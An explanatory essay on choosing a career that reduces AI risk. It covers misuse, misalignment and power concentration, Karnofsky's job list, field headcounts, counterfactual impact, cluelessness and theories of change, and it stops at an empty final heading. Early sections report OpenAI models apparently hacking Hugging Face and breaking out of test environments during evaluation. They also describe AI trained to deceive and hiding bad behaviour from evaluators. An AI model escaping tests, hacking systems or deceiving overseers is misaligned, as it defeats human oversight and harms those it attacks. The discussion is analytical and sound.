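# Choosing a career that helps with AI risk

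## What people who work on AI risk do

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, whether through its own aims, misuse, or the power it gives to a few people. Safety work is any work meant to lower that chance. Programmers and mathematicians do part of it, by running experiments on AI systems or proving theorems about them. The rest is mostly ordinary professional work. Civil servants draft rules, security engineers guard computers, lawyers read contracts, and managers hire people and raise the money to pay them. These people work for governments, universities, non-profits and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

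### Three dangers

A misaligned AI has aims that its makers did not intend. Holden Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), a post on the blog Cold Takes, explains how this could happen. Developers train AI largely by trial and error, rewarding the outputs that people judge to be good. When those people are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and may unintentionally teach the AI to deceive. Karnofsky expects a powerful system trained this way to end up aiming for particular states of the world, much as a chess program aims for checkmate, and to deceive people when that helps. Even systems only about as able as a skilled person could overpower humanity if companies ran enough copies of them throughout the economy.

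In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's later technical account showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in is a small example of AI systems doing damage that nobody had asked for while the people overseeing them reacted too late. It wasn't a catastrophe, and it's weak evidence about whether a future system would try to seize control of anything larger.

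In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. People already try to misuse AI. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it tied to a China-linked campaign against American data centres and tariffs. The campaign achieved "basically nothing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026). The serious worry is what people could do with much stronger help, above all in biology, where better tools might let someone with basic training kill millions.

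Concentration of power is the danger with the least direct evidence. The argument is that if AI can pack hundreds of years of technological progress into a few months, a country or company a few months ahead would effectively have technology hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. Karnofsky compares this to the handful of small European states that once took over much of the world. The result could be terrible even if the AI were perfectly obedient, depending on whom it obeyed.

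Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave this at least a 5% chance. Qureshi also cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who calls worries about extinction "preposterous". Researchers may exaggerate or play down the dangers of their own subject, so the survey shows little more than that the concern is common among people who build the technology.

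### Four ways to lower the risk

Karnofsky groups the remedies under four headings: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and strong security.

Alignment researchers look for ways to build AI that has no unintended aims and can still compete with the best systems, because companies won't use a safe version that is much worse. Karnofsky describes three hopes. Researchers might learn to read a model's internal workings and see directly what it is aiming for. They might keep systems limited, for instance by leaving certain information out of their training. Or they might use AI systems to criticise and supervise one another. None of these has to work forever, because early safe systems could take over much of the remaining research. The main difficulty is measuring whether an AI is safe, since one that hides its bad behaviour may look safe, just as the cyclist Lance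 Armstrong looked unusually clean while he was doping.

Most of the day-to-day work in technical AI safety research is programming. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes empirical researchers who design and run tests of existing models, and a smaller number of theorists who spend much of their time on proofs.

Standards and monitoring would require every potentially dangerous project to show that its systems are safe and its security is strong. Karnofsky imagines this developing in stages. A few companies would commit in advance, others would follow because refusing would put off employees and investors, and governments would later write the same principles into regulations and treaties. Even an imperfect system would help, because companies would have to make progress on safety to make money. This work is part of AI governance,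 which covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that guide how people build and use AI, as well as the work of creating them.

The hope behind careful AI projects is that a company near the front of the race will use its position to reduce the danger. It could test its own models hard and warn the world about what it finds, lobby for regulation, or use its best systems for alignment research. Karnofsky admits that staying in the lead and being careful may conflict, since most of the work that keeps a company ahead doesn't make it careful. He also discloses a personal stake, as his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI when he wrote.

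Strong security matters because a trained model is only software, so a thief who copies it has the whole thing. If reckless groups can steal models from careful ones, the careful ones lose any time they gain by going slowly. Karnofsky thought it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment research.

### The jobs

In the same post, Karnofsky listed the jobs he wished more people would take. The list is now old, and he expected it to change a lot from year to year, but it corrects a common assumption about who can help. In the table below, a generalist is someone whose main skill is organising, managing or communicating rather than research or engineering.

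| Job, in Karnofsky's 2023 list | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | Technical ability, not necessarily in AI |
| Information security | Security expertise, or willingness to start in a junior post |
| Other roles at AI companies | Open to generalists, with major pros and cons |
| Government and the think tanks that advise it | Open to generalists, but slow to have an effect |
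| Politics | Open to generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | A strong record of predictions; part-time work possible |
| "Meta" careers, which help others into useful jobs | Mixed; open to generalists |
| Projects with little or no guidance | An immediate sense of being the right person |

None of the work listed in the table requires a background in AI. Even in research, Karnofsky had seen people switch from fields such as physics and succeed very quickly.

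The 80,000 Hours list has since grown longer and more specific. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours ranked AI governance first among its career paths and technical safety research second, assuming a person fit each path equally well. In April 2026 it had six paths focused on AI: governance and policy, technical research, field-building, information security, expertise in AI hardware, and safety and governance work related to China. Field-building means recruiting, training, placing and connecting the people who do safety work, so it covers much of what Karnofsky called "meta". By June, 80,000 Hours had added advocacy and macrostrategy research.

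Advocates build relationships with decision makers, campaign for or against policies, and organise public movements. Macrostrategy researchers ask which threats are the biggest and what a good outcome would look like. The addition of macrostrategy research is partly a change of label, since "research into global priorities" disappeared from the general list at about the same time.

A review of grantmaking for AI safety followed in autumn 2026, as did Rob Wiblin's essay *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The essay argues that holding the companies to account is now a career in its own right, with room for investigators, campaign organisers and experts who can brief journalists. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had included some of this work among the projects that barely existed and that only unusually independent people should attempt. His list included safety standards, outside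 audits and "thinking and stuff". Several of these projects have since become jobs that an employer might advertise, though in some cases there are not many.

### How many people do this work

There is no proper census, and the most careful published count dates from 2025. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations that do safety work and estimates the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output. The total is about 1,100 full-time posts, up from McAleese's estimate of 400 for 2022. About 600 are in technical work and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese estimates annual growth at about 21% for technical staff and 30% for the rest. If both rates held for another year, the total would be a little under 1,400 in late 2026.

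That figure is almost certainly too low, because the list consists mainly of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and plenty of relevant research happens elsewhere, particularly in universities, without that name. One reader of the analysis noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might be short by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a simpler model, which gives an organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, and this weakens the reader's inference.

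Broader guesses are higher. In February 2026 Qureshi put the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone, and mentions newer estimates that the charity commissioned but has not published. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But Olson relied on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, which employ only part of the field.

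The best current estimate is a few thousand, based on the judgement of people who know the organisations rather than on a count. For comparison, Qureshi notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people.

The split between technical and other roles is even less certain. The count misses university researchers, who would raise the technical share. But McAleese sorted organisations rather than individuals, and technical organisations also need people to recruit, run events and raise money, as 80,000 Hours points out. People do seem clearly to be spread very unevenly across types of work. 80,000 Hours guesses that there are only dozens of dedicated macrostrategy researchers in the world. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory, told 80,000 Hours that about 50 engineers worldwide work on verifying what AI chips are used for, which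 any agreement to slow AI down would depend on.

### A lawyer with three offers

Suppose a commercial lawyer who wants to lower AI risk has three job offers. A state attorney general who is suing an AI company needs another litigator, a charity that does field-building wants its first senior in-house lawyer, and a frontier AI company wants someone to negotiate contracts for new data centres. The first two offers resemble real cases. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. 80,000 Hours was advertising for a general counsel that autumn.

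The charity post is safety work even though the lawyer would never work on an AI model. The data-centre post supports capabilities work, which is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its purpose. Despite the lawyer's good intentions, the company will use the new computers to train and run stronger models.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lower AI risk. In the state lawsuit, for example, the state might win or settle, the terms would require the company to test its models more thoroughly before release, the tests would catch a dangerous model, and the company would hold it back. Writing down the steps shows which is weakest. The suits are about harm to children, so a court could order excellent protections for children that have no bearing on whether a model can break out of a test or help make a weapon. Winning the case may therefore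 be well worthwhile but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The counterfactual effect of a job is the difference between what happens if this person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If the attorney general's next candidate is nearly as good, the lawyer's counterfactual effect is the small difference between the two candidates, however important the case. The effect may be larger at the charity. 80,000 Hours wrote that some of its most ambitious plans depended on legal questions that it could not yet answer quickly, such as how much policy work a British charity may take on. It already had a legal operations specialist and outside law firms, so the new lawyer's effect would be limited to the plans that would otherwise have stalled. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the AI company could fill its post within weeks, the lawyer won't delay the data centres by much by turning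 it down.

Another question is whether the work does more good than harm, which is most obviously open to dispute for jobs at AI companies. Karnofsky writes that a company more careful than its rivals might do enough good with its lead to justify speeding up AI. Critics hold that such jobs advance dangerous technology before anyone has prepared for it, a view Karnofsky calls "pretty reasonable". Other jobs can also have unexpected effects. For example, a company that fears lawsuits might test its models more, or it might stop writing down what its tests find.

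Any of these jobs can therefore help, change nothing, or do harm. The lawyer's work helps if the settlement forces a kind of testing that later stops a dangerous release. It changes nothing if the case ends in a fine that the company barely notices, or if the other candidate for the job would have won the case just as well. It does harm if the data centres open sooner because of the lawyer's skill and the company trains a model that it can't control. Even technical safety research can do harm, and 80,000 Hours lists "a real risk of doing harm" among its drawbacks.

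## Why an unfocused choice can achieve nothing or do harm

The argument against taking the first AI safety job that comes up has four premises: a few jobs matter far more than the rest, most change nothing, some do damage, and no market signal shows people which kind they have. If all four hold, someone who chooses without much thought will probably achieve nothing and may make things worse.

### How well the premises hold up

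The best evidence that a few options matter far more than the rest comes from global health. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) describes Toby Ord's review of data on about 100 health programmes in developing countries, which compared how many years of illness each prevented per dollar. The best programmes were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median.

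Careful choosing multiplies a person's effect by less than 50, because someone who picks at random will sometimes pick an excellent programme. Their average result is the mean of all the programmes, and the few excellent ones raise the mean well above the median. The best global health programmes are only about ten times better than the mean, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, and the gap shrinks further after allowing for measurement error. Nobody has comparable figures for jobs in AI safety.

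*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024) argues that almost every outcome has many contributors, so once the credit is shared among them, nobody gets hundreds of times more than anyone else. This is a good objection to ranking people but a weaker one to comparing jobs, because someone with two offers needs to know what would change if they took one rather than the other, which doesn't require dividing up credit. The essay also accepts that it is very important to distinguish harmful, neutral and useful work, and its author later softened some of its conclusions.

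The nearest evidence for the premise that most jobs change nothing is the record of social programmes. In 2017 80,000 Hours asked several experts how often such programmes work, and concluded that perhaps over 80% of individual projects fail to deliver a reasonable effect for their cost when tested in large randomised trials. Businesses do no better, as Google and Microsoft have reportedly run 13,000 trials of new products and strategies, and 80 to 90% found no significant effect. Some of these projects may have had real benefits that were too small to detect. Still, most fell short even though the people behind them were mostly competent and wanted them to work.

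The same review includes a guess that 1 to 10% of social projects have negative effects. The share could well be higher in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area the charity recommends, since people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. The losses also have no natural limit, because a bad safety project can set back other people's work, for instance by convincing a company that a dangerous model is safe.

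A bakery that sells bad bread loses customers, but a safety project can keep its funding for years without protecting anyone, because the people who pay for it are usually not the people it is meant to protect. Salaries are no better a guide than funding, because employers pay for what the work is worth to them. Testing whether projects work could replace the missing feedback from customers, but only 1 or 2% of social programmes get a randomised trial, and those are much easier to test than safety projects.

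These premises make it likely that an unfocused choice achieves nothing, but whether it does harm on average depends on how much harm the bad jobs do.

### A hundred jobs

In an invented example, 10 of 100 jobs have a counterfactual effect of +10 in some arbitrary unit, 70 have an effect of 0 and 20 have an effect of -3. Someone who picks at random has a 70% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing harm and a 10% chance of doing good. The average effect is still positive, at +0.4, because the good jobs add up to +100 and the harmful ones to -60.

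If each harmful job is instead worth -10, the same number of harmful jobs adds up to -200, and the average pick is worth -1. The average pick breaks even when each harmful job is worth -5. Two people could therefore agree on how many safety jobs do harm and still disagree about whether a random choice is a good idea.

The table also includes people who don't choose at random. The first tends to end up in harmful jobs, perhaps because those employers recruit harder. The others have some skill at avoiding harmful jobs, finding good ones, or both.

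| How the person chooses | Chance of a good job | Chance of a harmful job | Average if harm is -3 | Average if harm is -10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts towards harmful jobs | 10% | 30% | +0.1 | -2 |
| At random | 10% | 20% | +0.4 | -1 |
| Avoids half the harm | 10% | 10% | +0.7 | 0 |
| Finds good jobs more often | 30% | 20% | +2.4 | +1 |
| Does both | 30% | 10% | +2.7 | +2 |

The person in the last row is not an expert, and 60% of the time they take a job that changes nothing. Yet they average +2 even when the harms are large. Most of the improvement comes from finding good jobs. Tripling the chance of a good job adds 2 to the average in either column, while halving the chance of a harmful one adds 0.3 or 1, depending on how large the harms are. Halving the chance of a harmful job would add as much as tripling the chance of a good one only if each harmful job were worth -20.

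The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would expect real jobs to look more like the milder column. He thinks that for people who make a serious effort to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the possibility that it does more harm than good. His reason is that changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so people rarely do it by accident. He grants that perhaps half of all well-meant actions make the world worse through long chains of accidents, but nobody can foresee those when choosing a job.

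Christiano expects the numbers to differ for people who seek political power or influence, or who set out to undermine somebody else's plans, and he has some sympathy for extreme caution in biosecurity. Much AI governance and advocacy work falls under the first two exceptions, so his remark should reassure researchers more than lobbyists. Good intentions also don't guarantee good results in this field. Someone who hoped to benefit the world might easily have decided to build more intelligent machines, which may prove very harmful.

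### The odds for one person

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky about well-scoped work, meaning projects with clear goals and deliverables. He asked whether someone doing such work could be at least 60% confident that it was beneficial, or whether the odds were more like 51/49.

Wiblin's estimate of the odds that work helps rather than hurts depended on the time span. Over a billion years, 51/49 sounded realistic to Wiblin. The odds were closer to 60/40 for today's work on alignment, security or reading the internal workings of models, if judged 20, 30 or 50 years from now. Wiblin also thought it overwhelmingly likely that any particular piece of work would not matter, so the 60/40 applies only to the minority that do.

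Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51/49. One reason is that reducing one danger can worsen another. A technique that keeps AI systems under control also helps whoever controls them, including people who want to seize power. Another reason is that people overestimate how reliably good their own actions are, and the more considerations they discover, the closer to even the odds become. Karnofsky conceded that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone who hopes to have a smaller effect, but said most people who go into AI want a very large one.

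Wiblin and Karnofsky disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because Wiblin was talking about decades and Karnofsky mostly about the whole future. The difference still matters for someone choosing a career. If the possible good and the possible harm are equally large, say +1 and -1, then 60/40 odds of doing good average out to +0.2, and 51/49 odds to +0.02. Karnofsky accepts the tenfold lower value because the stakes are so high, and told listeners it was "insane" if they had never looked for a job in AI safety.

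Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and has a family stake in it, and he said in the interview that listeners shouldn't simply trust people at AI companies. It isn't obvious which way this would bias his estimate. Near-even odds hardly make Anthropic's work look good, but they weaken the criticism that jobs at AI companies are unusually dangerous, because if he is right, the critics' own work is almost as much of a gamble. Neither Wiblin nor Karnofsky had data behind their figures, which are best read as "somewhat more likely to help" and "I can barely tell".

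### The odds for a whole field

Wiblin objected that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, putting the chance of a better outcome at only 51% would seem too pessimistic. Karnofsky replied that there was no contradiction, because a larger sample has less noise.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 2,500 people each have a 52% chance of a career worth +1 and a 48% chance of one worth -1. The average career is worth 0.52 - 0.48 = 0.04, so the expected total is 2,500 × 0.04 = 100. If the careers are independent, the actual total will typically differ from 100 by about the square root of 2,500, or 50, which is the standard deviation. A total below zero would be about two standard deviations below the expected total, which happens roughly 2% of the time. The field is therefore about 98% likely to do good overall, even though each person in it has only a 52%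 chance of doing good.

Now suppose that the careers are slightly linked, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two of them. Learning that one person's career had done good would raise the chance that another person's had from 52% to only about 52.5%. But 2,500 people make more than three million pairs, and together these small links multiply the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) by 1 + (2,499 × 0.01), or about 26. The standard deviation rises from 50 to about 255, so the expected total of 100 is now only 0.4 standard deviations above zero. If the totals follow a bell curve, the chance that the field does good overall drops to about 65%.

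Recruiting more people hardly helps after that. With 5,000 careers, the chance would be about 99.8% if they were independent, but it stays at about 65% with a correlation of 0.01, and no number of recruits can raise it above 66%.

A correlation like this could easily come from a shared belief. Suppose most people in the field rely on the same view about which companies or policies are safest, and everyone's odds rise or fall together by about five percentage points depending on whether that view is right. If it's wrong and the odds fall from 52% to 47%, then 2,500 people will almost certainly do more harm than good overall, however hard each of them works. People who copy one another's choices, or all follow the same adviser, lose most of the benefit of being a large group. It is better for them to reach their own conclusions and spread out. Karnofsky gives similar advice for a different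 reason, recommending that people who can't tell which of two options would do more good go where they will thrive, and adding that it is probably better for the community to spread out a little.

The model's assumption that every career has an effect is optimistic. If nine careers in ten change nothing and the rest keep the same 52-to-48 odds, even 2,500 independent careers are only about 73% likely to do good overall. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) gives a very tentative guess of 60% that the field has been good on balance so far. Anyone who gives a figure that low must think either that people in the field share many of their mistakes or that a few careers decide the total. Otherwise, even a slight advantage for each person would have added up to a higher probability.

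Independent judgement can also do harm when one person's action affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. 80,000 Hours describes this problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When each person acts on their own estimate of a risky project, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If ten people each have a 5% chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. With a hundred people, the chance is over 99%. It's useful for people to choose their careers independently, but they should consult others before doing anything irreversible.

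### Whether anyone can know the odds

All of this assumes that people can put some odds on doing good, even if the odds are close to even, and a more sceptical view denies that they can. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, a person has no reason to expect an action's distant effects to be good rather than bad. Holding a door open for a stranger might change which children are born a century later, but that could be good or bad, so it seems fair to ignore it. In the complex form, a person has real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Safety work looks like the complex form, since there are specific reasons to think it will prevent a catastrophe and others to think it will backfire.

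Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has developed this into a general argument. Someone who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, has a reason to prefer one job to another only if they can expect its total consequences to be better. That requires some idea of how they would compare the two jobs if they were far better informed. But no one has thought in any detail about most of the possible consequences over the whole future, so any estimate of the total would be arbitrary, and the person has no impartial reason to prefer either job. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how safety work can backfire, DiGiovanni applies this argument to AI and doubts that anyone can weigh the benefits against the harms without "making an arbitrary call".

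DiGiovanni's claim is similar to saying that a safety job's value, relative to a person's present job, could be anything from -5 to +5, depending on assumptions that the evidence can't settle. An extra benefit of 1 moves the range to between -4 and +6, which still includes zero, so the person is no nearer to a decision. This is different from saying that the odds are 50/50, because if the two jobs were worth exactly the same, any small extra benefit would settle the matter.

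Jesse Clifton ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. Clifton stepped down in January 2025 after becoming increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, 2025). The other researchers on the Center's conceptual team had come to a similar view. Clifton took a part-time role leading animal welfare grantmaking at a funder, Polaris Ventures, but wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem.

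Clifton's firmest claim was about preventing extreme suffering. Clifton thought it only plausible that the problem extends to improving the world in general, and took a new job that included some grantmaking on AI. The arguments didn't persuade the board or other staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over, said they took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the mission should continue. The Center was later raising money for its work in 2026.

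*Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* applies the idea to careers more broadly. It argues that "we simply don't know" whether safety work is good, not that it is bad. Part of its case is that human survival might lead to the settlement of space, which could be bad if it spreads more suffering than happiness. This sceptical argument depends on the very distant future, and someone who wants to stop an engineered pandemic in the 2030s may not feel that they need a view on that.

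The simplest reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, leaving only the effects that people can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Another reply is that people lose nothing by carrying on, because no other job is better if the sceptics are right, and the original reasons still hold if they're wrong. This is a sensible answer for somebody who already does safety work and likes it. It is less convincing for someone who would have to make a large sacrifice, because considerations such as family, honesty or helping people nearby still count when the total consequences are unknowable, and they may favour a different job.

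More technical replies appeared in August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, held a week of debate on DiGiovanni's argument (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*). The accompanying competition received 76 essays (Aldred, 2026, *Results*). The winning essay accepted that people can't rank all their options but argued that they should rule out any option that isn't the best under at least one reasonable set of assumptions, and choose from the rest. A judge replied that this is very weak support for a choice. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one set of assumptions and terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

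Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring the degree of support for an option instead of asking a yes-or-no question. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the example above, the safety job's range of -4 to +6 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 5. The present job is the zero point, so the score is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, which is weak but positive support for the safety job. A score above 1 would mean that the safety job comes out better on every assumption. As a judge pointed out, the difficulty is that nobody knows where the ranges really begin and end.

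The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds and withheld a prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument has no good answer, because DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges.

Giving out bed nets to prevent malaria is about as safe a way of doing good as anyone has found. Yet Karnofsky replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that if people judged it by its effects on all future generations, the odds that it does good would also be very close to 50/50. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from looking so far ahead and not from AI, so it is no reason for someone who judges their work by its effect on the whole future to leave AI for global health.

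AI has some extra uncertainty because almost any goal in AI has a group working for the opposite, whereas nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die. Over a few decades, bed nets are still the safer choice, but Wiblin's 60/40 is also a reasonable guess for the better safety projects. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in their own or their children's lifetime can accept those odds without having an opinion about the next billion years.

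## Deciding which danger to work on and how a job could reduce it

Before comparing jobs, a person has to pick a danger and a way of reducing it. These choices are linked because reducing each danger takes people with different skills. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd called loss of control over AI probably the most important and neglected risk. He sees concentration of power as more a problem of social science and geopolitics, which needs many people without technical skills. In his view, protection against pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. Someone who has spent ten years running factories could therefore choose to work on pandemics even if they agree with Todd's ranking.

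Karnofsky compares threats by asking whether each one extends a harm that has already happened. In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave cyberattacks a low priority because hackers had done very little damage to power and water systems compared with people who attacked them physically. This test stops people from planning their careers around far-fetched plots, but it is biased against new dangers such as an AI takeover, which also has no precedent. A year after the interview, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

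### A chain of claims

A theory of change is easier to check when it is written as a list of claims, each with a rough probability. Suppose someone wants a law that makes AI companies report incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment. They think the law has a 30% chance of passing, a 50% chance of being enforced if it passes, and a 20% chance of changing companies' conduct if it is enforced. The chance of all three happening is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows what three people might add.

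| Person | Claim they make more likely | Before | After | Whole chain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner who knows the legislators | The law passes | 30% | 36% | 3.6% |
| Litigator in the attorney general's office | The state enforces it | 50% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Engineer who has investigated accidents | Companies change their conduct | 20% | 30% | 4.5% |

The campaigner and the litigator each raise the probability of their own claim by a fifth, so each adds 0.6 percentage points to the probability that the whole chain holds. The engineer, who can turn a pile of reports into specific repairs, raises the probability of the least likely claim by half and adds 1.5 points. The least likely claim has the most room for improvement, though its probability may be low because nobody knows how to raise it.

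New York already has a law of this kind, the RAISE Act. Before the governor's decision, Neyman (2025) wrote in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that the bill would require developers whose training runs cost over $100 million to report safety incidents to state authorities. The governor signed it in December 2025, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). Once a law has passed, the 30% in the example becomes 100% and the chain starts at 10%. The campaigner can then add nothing, while the litigator adds 2 points and the engineer adds 5. Someone who wrote their chain a year ago should check it again before applying for jobs.

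The invented chain is also incomplete, because it ends with the change in the companies' conduct. It still needs at least the claim that the new conduct would prevent a catastrophe.

Neyman's post estimates, step by step, how much electing Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, to Congress would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Neyman guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for 10% of what the government does about AI, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better at it. Neyman then doubled the result because Bores might rise to a higher office, which gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2, or 1 in 5,000. Neyman also estimated that donating $85,000 on the campaign's first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and so lower the risk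 by about 1 in 500,000.

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the part of the model that runs from donations to votes. The structure held up well, but the cost of an extra vote was so uncertain that Dickens's middle estimates spanned a factor of ten. Dickens also pointed out that the later part, from winning a seat to lowering the risk, is much harder to estimate.

Bores lost the primary in June 2026, trailing the winner 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). The loss is hardly evidence against Neyman, who had given Bores only a 20% chance. The spending is more informative. A political group backed by OpenAI investors spent more than $7 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million in support (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House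 primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Neyman had expected the opposition, but none of the model's seven inputs covered large sums spent supporting Bores, which presumably made each small donation matter less.

### Checking the chain

Multiplying guesses can also make almost anything look hopeless. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One mistake is to estimate the probability of a step without assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. In the example, the 20% should be the chance given that legislators have passed the law and the state is enforcing it. Companies would then be under unusual pressure, so 20% may be too low.

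People also overlook other routes to the same result. For instance, insurers might demand incident reports even if the law fails. That possibility makes better conduct more likely overall, but it counts in favour of the campaigner's job only if the campaign makes insurers more likely to act. A third problem is that people tend to choose middling probabilities. Multiplying seven claims at 50% each gives less than 1%, and a sceptic can lower the result further by adding another claim.

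Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he wanted to see how well the method works in practice before calling it a fallacy. Another reader, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, remembered the best forecasters using it all the time. So it seems reasonable to keep using the method without trusting the final figure too much. It is more useful for finding a plan's weak points, or for seeing that one plan is a hundred times less promising than another, than for distinguishing 3% from 4%.

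A researcher who studies the inner workings of models can usually name somebody who would use a result and what they would do with it. Researchers may still find it artificial to explain how their work would reduce a danger. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, complained to 80,000 Hours that safety people love to ask exactly how a piece of work will lead to good outcomes, when predicting the future is hard. His point is fair for basic research, because its eventual use is often a surprise.

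Working backwards from success can reveal claims that working forwards misses. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed experts, asking them to imagine that the field had prevented a catastrophe and explain how. It also asked whether their favoured work could backfire. BlueDot Impact's *Personal Theory of Impact* offers a more practical test, a free exercise that takes at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants read, talk to people in their chosen area and try a little of the work, then write one or two pages on what they would do with six months of full-time work and why. The exercise is meant for people who already know the basics of AI risk.

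### Hidden failure

A project can fail without the people who run it finding out. In the 2026 post *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, Brinkman calls this hidden failure and traces it to three causes. The project may address the wrong problem, such as algorithmic fairness when the real danger is misalignment. It may offer the wrong solution, such as a new way of looking inside models that doesn't help anyone make them safer. Or the people may do the work badly. Brinkman runs Lens Academy, which teaches AI safety strategy, and so has some interest in persuading people that strategy is difficult.

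Whether someone is working on the wrong problem depends on what they want. Someone who cares about fair algorithms for their own sake isn't failing by working on them. One reader similarly argued that alignment is valuable only if it helps people survive and flourish, so a chain of reasoning that ends with an aligned AI must also claim that the AI would help people do that.

Brinkman's post sums this up as impact = adoption × effectiveness. Adoption is how much people use the work, and *Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI safety project*, from the same series, defines effectiveness as impact per unit of adoption. The formula is therefore true by definition, but it separates adoption, which people running a project can easily see, from effectiveness, which they can't easily see. A tool with 12 users after six months has plainly failed, but one with 12,000 users has also failed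 if its effectiveness is zero. If its effectiveness is negative, each new user adds to the harm.

For example, suppose a charity writes a test of whether AI models refuse 500 plainly worded requests for help with weapons. Every large company runs the test, publishes its score and cites the charity's paper. But every model scores above 99%, including models that a determined user can persuade to help within ten minutes, and no company has delayed a release or changed a model because of the result. The test is useless, even though the charity chose a serious problem, did careful work and found plenty of users. The test would be harmful if a company used its score as an excuse to skip harder tests. The charity could find out whether the test makes a difference by asking the companies what they would have done differently without it.

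People may avoid asking whether their work would reduce the danger. The *Two skillsets* post suggests that some want so badly not to contribute to a disaster that they decide their work is good before examining it. It helps to show the argument for the work to someone with no reason to be kind about it, such as a researcher who favours a rival approach.

### Judging for oneself or trusting an organisation

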